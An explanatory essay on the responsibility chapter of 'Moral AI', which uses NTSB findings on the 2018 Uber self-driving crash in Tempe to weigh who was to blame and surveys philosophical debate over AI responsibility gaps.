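# Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer on who is responsible when AI causes harm

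## The book, the 2018 Uber crash and the meaning of a responsibility gap

*Moral AI and How We Get There* (2024), by a neuroscientist, a philosopher and a computer scientist, describes the main moral problems that artificial intelligence raises and suggests what people can do about them. One chapter is about who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. It examines the question through one case, the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car struck in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

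Jana Schaich Borg, a neuroscientist, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher, both work at Duke University. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and has a post at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. All three were at Duke in 2021, when the Templeton World Charity Foundation's podcast *Machine Morality with Dr. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Dr. Jana Schaich Borg* featured their joint research on building human morality into machines.

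OpenAI funds some of that research. In her lecture slides *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg lists the company among her funders, along with the Templeton foundation and two Duke programmes. eWeek reported that OpenAI gave $1 million to a Duke team led by Sinnott-Armstrong, with Schaich Borg as co-investigator, for work on algorithms that predict people's moral judgments. This funding is for the research rather than the book, but it is relevant to what the authors say about the duties of AI developers because OpenAI is a leading developer.

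Penguin's description of *Moral AI* gives the book's main claim as follows: people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they think carefully about the values they want it to carry. The seven chapters ask what AI is, whether it can be safe, respect privacy, be fair, be responsible and incorporate human morality, and what we can do. Chapter 5, on responsibility, is the last on a particular moral problem. Chapter 6 covers the authors' own research, and chapter 7 presents their calls to action.

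Reviewers have treated the chapter as groundwork. Ethics Unwrapped, a business-ethics programme at the University of Texas, called it thorough and well done but passed over it as familiar. Szczęch (2025), in *Sztuczna Inteligencja*, a review for a Polish journal of theology and ethics, was harsher and read the first five chapters as loosely connected digressions before the last two. The chapter still merits a close reading because much of the argument about AI and responsibility depends on what "responsible" means.

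### Responsibility as being open to sanctions

According to Szczęch, the authors understand being responsible as being subject to sanctions, or penalties for wrongdoing. These can be moral, such as ostracism, shame and guilt, or legal, such as fines and prison. Asking who is responsible for harm done by an AI system therefore means asking who may be sanctioned for it.

"Subject to" has to mean *properly* subject to, since a crowd can shame an innocent person or let a guilty one go unpunished without changing who was responsible. Smuha (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, likewise describes a morally responsible person as a rightful candidate for blame or punishment, whether or not any follows. The harm may, for example, be too slight to be worth punishing.

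The definition separates responsibility from causation and duty, which people also call responsibility. Smuha illustrates the distinctions with a scientist who carries a glass tube of toxins through a laboratory. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is responsible for the deaths in the sense that she caused them, but few people would think of punishing her. If she drops the tube on purpose to kill her colleagues, she becomes a candidate for punishment, although the physical chain of events is almost the same. Before anything breaks, she also has a duty to seal the room and check her tubes for cracks. That duty concerns what she must do, whereas a sanction responds to what she has already done.

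The three senses of responsibility are related. Nobody can fairly be blamed for an outcome they had no part in, and neglecting a duty to prevent harm is one of the most common ways to become blameworthy. But one sense applies without another often enough to cause confusion. For example, a car can cause a death without being open to blame, and an engineer can have a duty of care without having caused any harm.

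Moral responsibility is also distinct from legal liability. In the book's sense, being morally responsible for a harm means being properly subject to moral sanctions for it. Legal liability means being subject to legal sanctions or having to pay compensation. Under strict liability, which the law applies to some activities and products, a company can owe damages without proof that it was careless. A victim's family can therefore receive money even when nobody deserves blame.

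### The conditions, and how a machine can leave everyone short of them

Philosophers use conditions to determine who is responsible for an outcome, and two of them are central to the debate about AI. The *control condition* requires that the person had enough control over the outcome. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person foresaw the outcome or should have foreseen it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts also require that the person was free to act otherwise, but coercion is not an issue in the Tempe case.

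The words "should have" matter because ignorance excuses a person only if they could not reasonably have known better. In Smuha's example, a driver who did not know that red means stop runs a red light and causes an accident. Her ignorance is no excuse, since anyone who drives has a duty to know the rule. There is more disagreement about how much control a person needs to be responsible, and when they need it, and many of the hard cases depend on the answer.

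Both conditions are harder to meet when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Sony's robot dog AIBO, released in 1999, could adapt its programmed walk to the shape of its owner's house. Suppose that after some months an AIBO has developed an odd, fast turn at the top of the stairs, and a visitor trips over the dog and breaks a hip. The programmers wrote the learning procedure but not the turn, and they had never seen those stairs. The owner switched the dog on but had no say in how it walked. If neither the programmers nor the owner could reasonably have predicted the turn, then everyone involved lacks both control and knowledge.

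This is a *responsibility gap*: a case in which an AI system causes harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. On the book's definition, people want to impose a sanction and find no proper target for it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term for learning machines in 2004. The worry has grown with the technology, since, as Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), observes, the AI systems that perform best, such as deep neural networks, tend to be the hardest to control and understand. (Kiener himself denies that there is a gap.)

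The AIBO story illustrates a responsibility gap only if the makers could not have foreseen the outcome. It is not enough that nobody happened to think of it. If any competent toy maker would have expected a robot dog that taught itself to walk to get under people's feet, the makers meet the knowledge condition, and the case for a gap is much weaker.

Two other situations look like gaps but are not. When someone treads in chewing gum on the pavement, Smuha notes, there is a culprit, but that person has walked off. And when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a series of failings had contributed, from doors left open to a cargo deck without watertight bulkheads. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each of them answered for. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Many people work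 on AI systems too, so an accident can easily look like a gap when several people are in fact responsible.

The chapter outline in *Moral AI*, Conitzer's slide deck about the book, considers in turn whether the human driver, the people who contributed to the AI, Uber, the government or the AI itself was responsible. Only then does it raise the possibility of a responsibility gap, in which nobody was responsible. The order makes sense because a gap exists only if none of these candidates is responsible, which depends on the details of what happened.

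### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The fullest record of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents to prevent more of them. It does not assign fault or impose sanctions, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

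Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of North Mill Avenue at 9:58 on a Sunday evening. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a test route. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

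The system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The typical goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to continue along the lane.

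Whenever the system changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history. It also treated any object in the class "other" as stationary, with no goal. After each reclassification, the system could therefore register a person walking steadily across a road as a stationary object that had just appeared. The NTSB adds that the design made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians.

The car's own data give the sequence.

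| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg for the first time; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Lidar detects her; static, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and travelling along the left lane |
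| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; steering around her no longer possible; system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
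| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and she died at the scene. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console from about six seconds to about one second before the collision.

The speeds in the table fall because the car was slowing for a right turn on its planned route. The NTSB found that the system did not reduce speed in response to Herzberg. The gradual slowdown planned in the last fifth of a second may not have begun before Vasquez took the wheel.

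Uber built in the one-second hold because its engineers worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist. When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the human took over. It did not signal to the human that the second had started. After the hold, it could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and a further limit applied to how abruptly the braking could build up. The system braked this way only if doing so could avoid the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

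By a rough calculation, the car needed about 87 feet to stop from 43 mph, braking at a steady 7 metres per second squared. It was roughly 350 feet from the point of impact at the first radar detection, but only about 73 feet away when the system recognised the emergency.

The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and no response from the driver. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results are best treated as an upper bound on the system's performance.

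### Did the car detect her?

Accounts of the crash disagree on whether the car detected Herzberg. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, a teaching case that draws on the book, states that the car's sensors and AI "failed to detect Herzberg". But it also quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who describes the system switching between classifications of her, which it could hardly have done without detecting her. Press reports had the main point right within weeks. Fortune (2018), citing a story in The Information, reported that the software had detected her but that its tuning made it too ready to dismiss objects in its path.

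According to the NTSB's data, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the collision, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The "too ready to dismiss" explanation fits loosely at best, because the investigators traced the wrong predictions to the system changing her classification and discarding her tracking history. Older accounts give slightly different numbers, often because they rely on the NTSB's preliminary report. Urbanism Next's summary, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, gives the preliminary figures as detection at about 6 seconds and 43 mph, and a need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds. The final figures are 5.6 seconds, 44 mph and 1.2 seconds.

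The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact, but the system misclassified her. The question for the knowledge condition is therefore whether Uber's engineers foresaw, or should have foreseen, that people cross roads where there is no crosswalk. If the sensors had missed her, the question would instead be what the engineers knew, or should have known, about the limits of radar and lidar at night.

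## Who could be blamed for the Uber crash, and what the authors conclude

According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability*, the authors ask whether Herzberg, Vasquez, the car, Uber, its safety managers, its engineers or the Arizona officials who allowed the tests were responsible, then add, "All of them? None of them?" The chapter then discusses six candidates. Szczęch summarises the arguments for and against each, and the crash record is detailed enough to check most of these arguments.

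### The driver and the pedestrian

Vasquez is the obvious candidate for blame because her job was to watch the road. The authors weigh the seconds she spent looking away against the possibility that the crash happened too fast for her to react.

According to the NTSB, the safety driver spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of Mill Avenue, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip, although Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She told investigators she had been attending to the driving system's tablet, but its data show no interaction at that time. Her lawyers later argued that she was only listening to the show and was looking at messages on a work phone.

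An attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. The NTSB started its estimate where the car left a bend, 243 feet and 3.9 seconds from impact, because drivers in a curve seldom look beyond their own lane. From there, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of Herzberg. That is only slightly longer than the 1.5 seconds or so that accident investigators often allow for reacting to something unexpected, but the estimate is cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the car's whole stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time without braking. By a rough calculation, the driver had nearer 2.7 seconds to react, and even braking too late to stop would have reduced the force of the impact.

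The argument that Vasquez lacked time to react therefore does little to excuse her. She did lack time once she looked up, one second before impact, but she had control over where she looked before that.

Vasquez has a better defence in what researchers call *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor machines poorly, especially when they rarely fail. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, cites evidence that even short sessions of monitoring a highly automated car reduce vigilance and slow reactions. It calls it surprising that the NTSB accepted this and still named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

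This defence works well for someone whose mind wanders, but less well for someone who starts a television show. The NTSB seems to have recognised the difficulty too, since it described the 26.5-second glance as deliberate but also called prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can choose to look at a phone and, after 73 trips, badly underestimate the danger of doing so.

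Herzberg could be blamed for wearing dark clothes, taking drugs and crossing where she should not have. Of these, her clothes matter least. Four days after the crash, police put an officer in a similar dark outfit near the spot at the same hour, and a colleague in the Uber car could see the officer from 637 feet away. Dark clothes also don't explain the software's mistakes, since the sensors did detect Herzberg.

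The methamphetamine in the pedestrian's blood is a more serious matter. The NTSB considered it a strong sign of impairment and noted that she could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. Arizona law required her to yield to traffic outside a crosswalk. It also required drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, so her breach did not relieve whoever was driving of that duty.

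The design of the street partly excuses her. A brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath leading to the place where she crossed. There were signs against crossing, but the two nearest faced the road. After her death, the city made the signs double-sided and replaced the bricks with rocks. According to Streetsblog USA, pedestrians had used that section before. The book doesn't include the city of Tempe among its six candidates for blame, though the case for blaming the city is stronger than the case for blaming her dark coat.

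Nobody can punish Herzberg now, but blaming her could still have reduced the damages her family could recover, because under comparative fault a court divides damages by each party's share of the fault.

### The engineers and Uber

Uber certainly knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, which bears on whether its engineers knew or should have known. Its test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company trained those drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet its software could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

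It is harder to say which engineers knew. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees, and the people who staged the dummies may not have written the path prediction. An engineer could also point out that everyone expected the test system to make mistakes and that a human was there to catch them. An engineer who relied on that human check has a fair complaint if the company then weakens it.

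That reply is weaker for the decisions that removed other protection, such as switching off Volvo's automatic braking. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency of their own radars and kept Volvo's system on, so they could overcome the radar conflict. A physical test also provides better evidence than Volvo's idealised simulation that the braking would have helped. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

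Uber's simulation of its revised software is less persuasive, because the company was testing its own software on a crash whose details it already knew. In the simulation, the system recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms after it dropped the one-second hold on emergency braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. The hold might have been harder to do without at 45 mph.

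Uber as a company could also be blamed for how it ran the tests. Szczęch reports that the authors cite low safety standards and earlier problems that the company ignored. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) notes that General Motors' Cruise, a competitor, used two.

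Uber also had reason to expect this kind of inattention. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of its safety drivers breaking the phone rule, fired nine and retrained the others. It had cameras facing the drivers in every car but, by its own account, checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Having caught 18 drivers with so little checking, it should have suspected that there were more. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's footage.

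In Uber's defence, it had a clear rule and a three-week training course, and the driver broke the rule. Its cars had also caused few crashes. In 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car. Those figures are some evidence in favour of the driving software, but little evidence of what would happen when the software failed and the only person on board was looking down. Uber chose to depend on one person's attention and seldom checked it, though it had the means to do so. On the control and knowledge conditions, the case against the company is the strongest of the six.

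### Arizona and the AI

Arizona regulated the tests very lightly. A 2015 executive order required little more than a person, inside or outside the car, who could direct it if necessary. A new order that took effect 17 days before the crash required a written safety statement only for cars with nobody inside, so Uber did not have to file one. The state had no process for checking the statements it did receive.

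According to Szczęch, the authors also fault Arizona for letting Uber test after California had forbidden it. California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in December 2016 because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. Uber later got the California permit, and the NTSB lists San Francisco among its test locations at the time of the crash. The comparison therefore shows that Arizona, unlike California, did not make Uber ask for permission, but not that Arizona ignored a finding that the cars were dangerous.

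Arizona plainly had control over Uber's tests. Its governor suspended them eight days after Herzberg died and could have set conditions on them earlier. The state could say that it was not alone in failing to regulate them, since the federal road-safety agency had set no standards for automated driving and only invited companies to submit safety assessments. The NTSB later recommended that Arizona make applicants explain how they would deal with inattentive safety drivers. If Arizona had required this in 2017, Uber would have had to defend putting one person in each car and rarely checking on them, though officials might not have seen the weakness in its answer.

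The remaining candidate for blame is the AI itself. According to Szczęch, the authors hold that current AI is not subject to legal sanctions but that moral ones may apply to it to some extent. Ostracism is the easiest to imagine, since people can refuse to ride in a car or share a road with it. Shame and guilt are harder to imagine because the AI would have to be able to feel them. Neil Lawrence, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes on the crash, says people have not built machines that understand or suffer the consequences of their errors. Engineers rewrote the Uber system after the crash, which looks more like repair than punishment.

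Szczęch complains that the book often describes AI as if it were a conscious agent, although the authors leave open whether it is one. This complaint is strongest when applied to the Uber crash, because if the driving system was only a tool, it could not be blamed, and its errors are evidence about the people who built and used it.

### What investigators found, and who paid

The NTSB does not assign blame, but it ranked the causes in its summary of the investigation. The probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. Contributing factors were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with complacency, all of which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight also contributed.

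The probable cause in the NTSB's report is the last thing that went wrong. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized what made that failure likely. In IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019), he describes the failures of both the driver and the system as "symptoms of a deeper problem", Uber's safety culture. In ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, he calls the collision "the last link of a long chain" of the company's decisions. We can't tell from either the finding or his remarks how to divide the blame.

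Uber settled with Herzberg's family (FreightWaves, *Uber's “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*), so no court ruled on the company's liability to them. In March 2019 the prosecutor, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

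| Candidate | NTSB's account of their part in the crash | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | Probable cause: distracted by her phone | Lost her job; criminal conviction and three years' probation |
| Herzberg | Further factor: crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired | Died in the crash |
| Engineers | No separate finding; design faults count among Uber's failings | No criminal charges |
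| Uber | Contributing factor: inadequate safety culture | Settlement with the family; Arizona suspended its tests; no criminal charges |
| Arizona | Further factor: insufficient oversight | Safety recommendations from the NTSB |
| The AI | Misclassified Herzberg and failed to predict her path | Uber changed the software |

The only criminal penalty went to Vasquez, who had the least say over how Uber designed and ran its tests. That doesn't make her conviction wrong. She had a specific duty, and the video and phone records made her breach of it much easier to prove than a crime by a company. According to Ethics Unwrapped, prosecutors rarely bring criminal cases against companies that sell products, partly because a fine is the only punishment available.

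The prosecutor's decision did not clear Uber morally either. A criminal charge needs a specific offence and proof beyond reasonable doubt, but people can reasonably blame a company on much less. The decision also came eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture.

### No verdict, and three worries about leaving it open

Szczęch reports that the authors do not try to settle who was to blame or divide the blame among the six. They warn that when such questions have no settled answer, responsibility becomes blurred, companies have less incentive to make their systems work well, victims have trouble getting compensation, and people shift responsibility onto the AI itself.

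Safety measures cost money. Putting a second person in every test car means paying a second wage, and reviewing camera footage takes time. If a company expects to pay nothing when its system hurts someone, these measures only add expense, and a competitor that skips them gets to market sooner. Conitzer and his co-authors worry that companies in this position will feel growing pressure to build products that are profitable but potentially unsafe.

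Uber's response is a partial test of this. Although it faced no criminal charge, it kept its cars off public roads for nine months. By the time it resumed, it had put the second person back in the cars, set up a safety department and installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. Bad publicity, the state's suspension and a federal investigation evidently gave it enough reason to make these changes. But that pressure came after someone had died, and the authors worry mainly about what a company does beforehand, when it is deciding whether one driver is enough.

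Victims can struggle to get compensation because they usually need to show that a particular party is liable. In one of the book's examples, a hospital's AI makes a mistake in detecting cancer, and a patient is treated needlessly or too late. The hospital may blame the software company, which may reply that the doctor should have checked. The patient has to pay for lawyers and experts, and could lose against each party in turn even though everyone agrees that something went wrong.

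Herzberg's family avoided this, at least in their claim against Uber. They faced one large company with money and a strong interest in ending the publicity quickly. A patient with a modest claim against several parties has much less leverage. The settlement also left the legal question unresolved, so the next family cannot cite a ruling.

Officials and managers can use AI as an excuse by saying that the algorithm made the decision. If nobody can explain how the algorithm works, the claim is hard to challenge. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, whom Ethics Unwrapped quotes, calls opaque AI systems a nearly bulletproof "accountability shield" for those in power. The excuse is attractive because a program can't pay damages or go to prison, so blaming it takes the blame off a person or company that could be held liable or punished.

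In Tempe, blame shifted the other way, from the system and its makers to the human in the driver's seat. This was possible because someone was in the seat, with a camera pointed at her. This danger differs from the one the authors describe, but it has the same cause. People tend to blame the easiest target when nobody has agreed in advance who is responsible for what.

### Is the chapter too superficial?

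Szczęch thinks the book's greatest weakness is that it treats most of its topics superficially, and he says more advanced readers will find little new in the first five chapters. He also can't tell whom the book is for, since the early chapters explain basics that the AI developers addressed in the last chapter don't need. Ethics Unwrapped, by contrast, called the book "thorough without being exhaustive" and recommended it as accessible to a wide audience.

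Penguin describes the book as a primer, and much of the complaint does not apply to a primer. A newcomer who finishes the chapter knows at least six places to look for responsibility and that there is a case for each, which is more than most news coverage of the crash offered. Szczęch himself thinks parts of the book suit less advanced readers. Declining to give a verdict is also defensible in an introduction, particularly on a case where the investigators' report and their chairman emphasized different things.

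But even a primer can tell its readers which arguments are weak. The NTSB report, published more than four years before the book, largely refutes two arguments in Szczęch's summary, the ones about the dark clothes and the lack of time to react. If the chapter lists these alongside Uber's missing safety plan without saying that they count for much less, a beginner could think the case is more evenly balanced than it is.

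## Whether AI really leaves no one responsible

The Uber crash is a poor example of a responsibility gap, since there is a strong case against the company. Philosophers who worry about gaps have in mind cases where everyone does their job properly and the machine still does something that nobody programmed or predicted. They disagree about whether anyone is responsible in such cases, and partly about what makes a sanction proper. The definition in *Moral AI* leaves that second question open.

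### Why there might be a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave and transfers control of it to the operator through the operating manual. The operator is then responsible for what the device does as long as it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. The manual can be unwritten, as it is for a candle. Someone who burns down their own house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

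Both halves of this rule are hard to apply to learning machines. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that keeps adjusting to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The building's owner could not have learned from any manual to expect this. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It can also deny that the lift was flawed, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Its engineers could not have checked in advance what the lift had learned, because they could test a neural network of that time with examples but could not read what it had stored.

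Matthias concludes that, for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be held responsible. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that no one is responsible for those actions.

He thinks harm without a culprit already happens. If a technician steering a Mars rover by radio loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. He also allows, in a footnote, that a manufacturer who sold the lift without proper warnings might be responsible for selling it. This is a significant concession because it moves attention from what the lift did that day to the earlier decision to sell it.

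Sparrow (2007) argues differently for a responsibility gap in *Killer Robots*. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its sensors worked and its orders were clear. It had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be a burden or that the killing would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

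Sparrow's argument depends on the idea that an autonomous agent acts on its own ends, so to the extent that the aircraft was autonomous, nobody else is responsible for what it did. Kneer and Christen (2024) summarise the rest of the argument in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*. Blaming the programmer or the commander would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because punishment involves suffering and machines cannot suffer. On this argument, neither the humans nor the machine can be held responsible.

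Sparrow thinks this matters in war because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death. Soldiers owe their enemies that respect, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Accidents will sometimes leave nobody responsible, but he considers it unethical to use a weapon that typically does so. Requiring a human to approve every strike would avoid the problem for a time, but he expects the growing speed of battle to force humans out of the decision.

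The weak step in the argument is the claim that one agent's autonomy frees everyone else of responsibility. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points to legal doctrines that cover people who direct others' actions to bad ends. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

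Lode Lauwaert and Ann-Katrien Oimann make the point with the example of a child soldier in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), their chapter in a handbook edited by Smuha. An officer arms a child, who then kills civilians. Many people would blame not the child but the officer, who knew that something like this could happen and that nobody could then stop it. Like the child, Sparrow's aircraft can act on its own but cannot answer for what it does. If the officer is responsible for what the child does, it is hard to see why the commander is not responsible for what the aircraft does.

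Sparrow's argument is also narrower than Matthias's, because it covers only machines that act on goals of their own. The Uber car misclassified a pedestrian, but it was not acting on goals of its own.

### Is it enough to foresee the kind of harm?

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that Matthias and Sparrow require too much control for responsibility. On the classical view, people are responsible for a harm if they helped to cause it, made a considered decision and knew the relevant risks. Matthias and Sparrow add that people must still have control once events are under way. Lauwaert and Oimann reject this with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure or have known when it would come. They still consider the driver responsible, because the driver knew a seizure was possible and chose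 to drive.

They treat users of AI in the same way. The owner of a self-driving car cannot predict when it will hit someone, but knows that cars hit cyclists. A commander knows that autonomous weapons may kill civilians. Anyone who takes such a risk, they argue, is a candidate for punishment if the harm occurs.

This is a good answer to some of Matthias's examples, such as a robot dog that teaches itself to gallop and runs into a small child. But the epilepsy example proves less than Lauwaert and Oimann need. People blame that driver because the risk was unreasonable. Every motorist knows that cars kill people, yet few would blame a careful motorist when a child runs out from behind a van. When someone foresees a general risk, it is fair to ask whether they should have taken it, but sometimes they were right to take it.

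Matthias also has an example of this, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. A healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis suffers a harm that everyone foresaw. But it is still hard to find anyone who did wrong, provided that the designers were open about the program's limits and the patient had no better option.

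The knowledge condition doesn't resolve the disagreement, because "the outcome" that a person should have foreseen can mean this particular accident or an accident of this kind. The definition in *Moral AI* doesn't resolve it either. It makes people responsible when sanctions are proper, and the two sides disagree about whether a sanction is proper after a reasonable gamble. We don't have to choose between them in the Tempe case, because Uber should have foreseen that its car would meet a jaywalker and also took an unreasonable risk.

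Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there can still be a responsibility gap when the kind of harm was unforeseeable. This is likely mostly with new technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms as an experiment and found that it copied itself much faster than expected. That was arguably an honest surprise at the time, but nobody could offer the same excuse now. Once a new kind of accident has happened, later accidents of that kind are harder to excuse.

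Another dispute is about how much responsibility is enough to rule out a gap. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that finding one responsible person refutes the claim of a gap. But they also think most people would hold a soldier less responsible for killing the wrong person because of faulty information from a drone than for killing the wrong person with a pistol. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) defines a gap more widely, as any case in which people bear less responsibility than seems called for. On that definition, the soldier's reduced responsibility could leave a gap even though the soldier is partly responsible.

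### Would a gap be so bad?

Lauwaert and Oimann argue that even if nobody is responsible, this need not be a moral disaster, because other means can serve the main purposes of holding people responsible. One purpose is prevention. If a hiring program ignores every letter from a woman, a programmer may be able to fix it without anyone being punished. Another is affirming the victim's dignity, which a funeral can do. Königs is similarly optimistic and puts the burden of proof on those who warn of a problem.

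The argument about prevention works better after an accident than before one. Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer fear that a company that expects no consequences may not bother to look for faults before an accident happens. The funeral is an even weaker substitute, because it honours the dead but does not tell the family why the person died, which Sparrow thought they had a right to know.

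Kiener bases an account of responsibility on that kind of right. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who took every precaution runs over a child through bad luck. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation of what happened, an assurance that he took care, and perhaps an apology.

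Kiener calls this *strict moral answerability*. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault and could not have foreseen the accident. He defends it using the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. Likewise, a driver whose precautions failed should do the next best thing for the family.

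When AI causes harm, many people meet this standard. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and an owner, Dan, who has fitted economical tyres with less grip. The software mistakes a break in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, and the tyres slip. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, and both people have to answer for it. Any testers, designers or regulators who had contributed would have to answer for it too.

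Real accidents can have as many contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and weak follow-up of earlier reports.

Kiener therefore thinks the trouble with AI is too much responsibility. Victims cannot in practice get an answer from everyone responsible, and picking a few would be arbitrary. He suggests that someone suitable could volunteer to answer for the harm, which would let others hold that person answerable without injustice.

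His proposal would give families something that money does not. But it would not close the gap as *Moral AI* defines it, because having to explain yourself is not a penalty. A hundred people could owe the family an explanation without any of them deserving punishment. Da Silva notes that there can be a gap in accountability even when there is none in answerability. Other philosophers deny that the lorry driver is even answerable, because the accident did not reflect his judgment.

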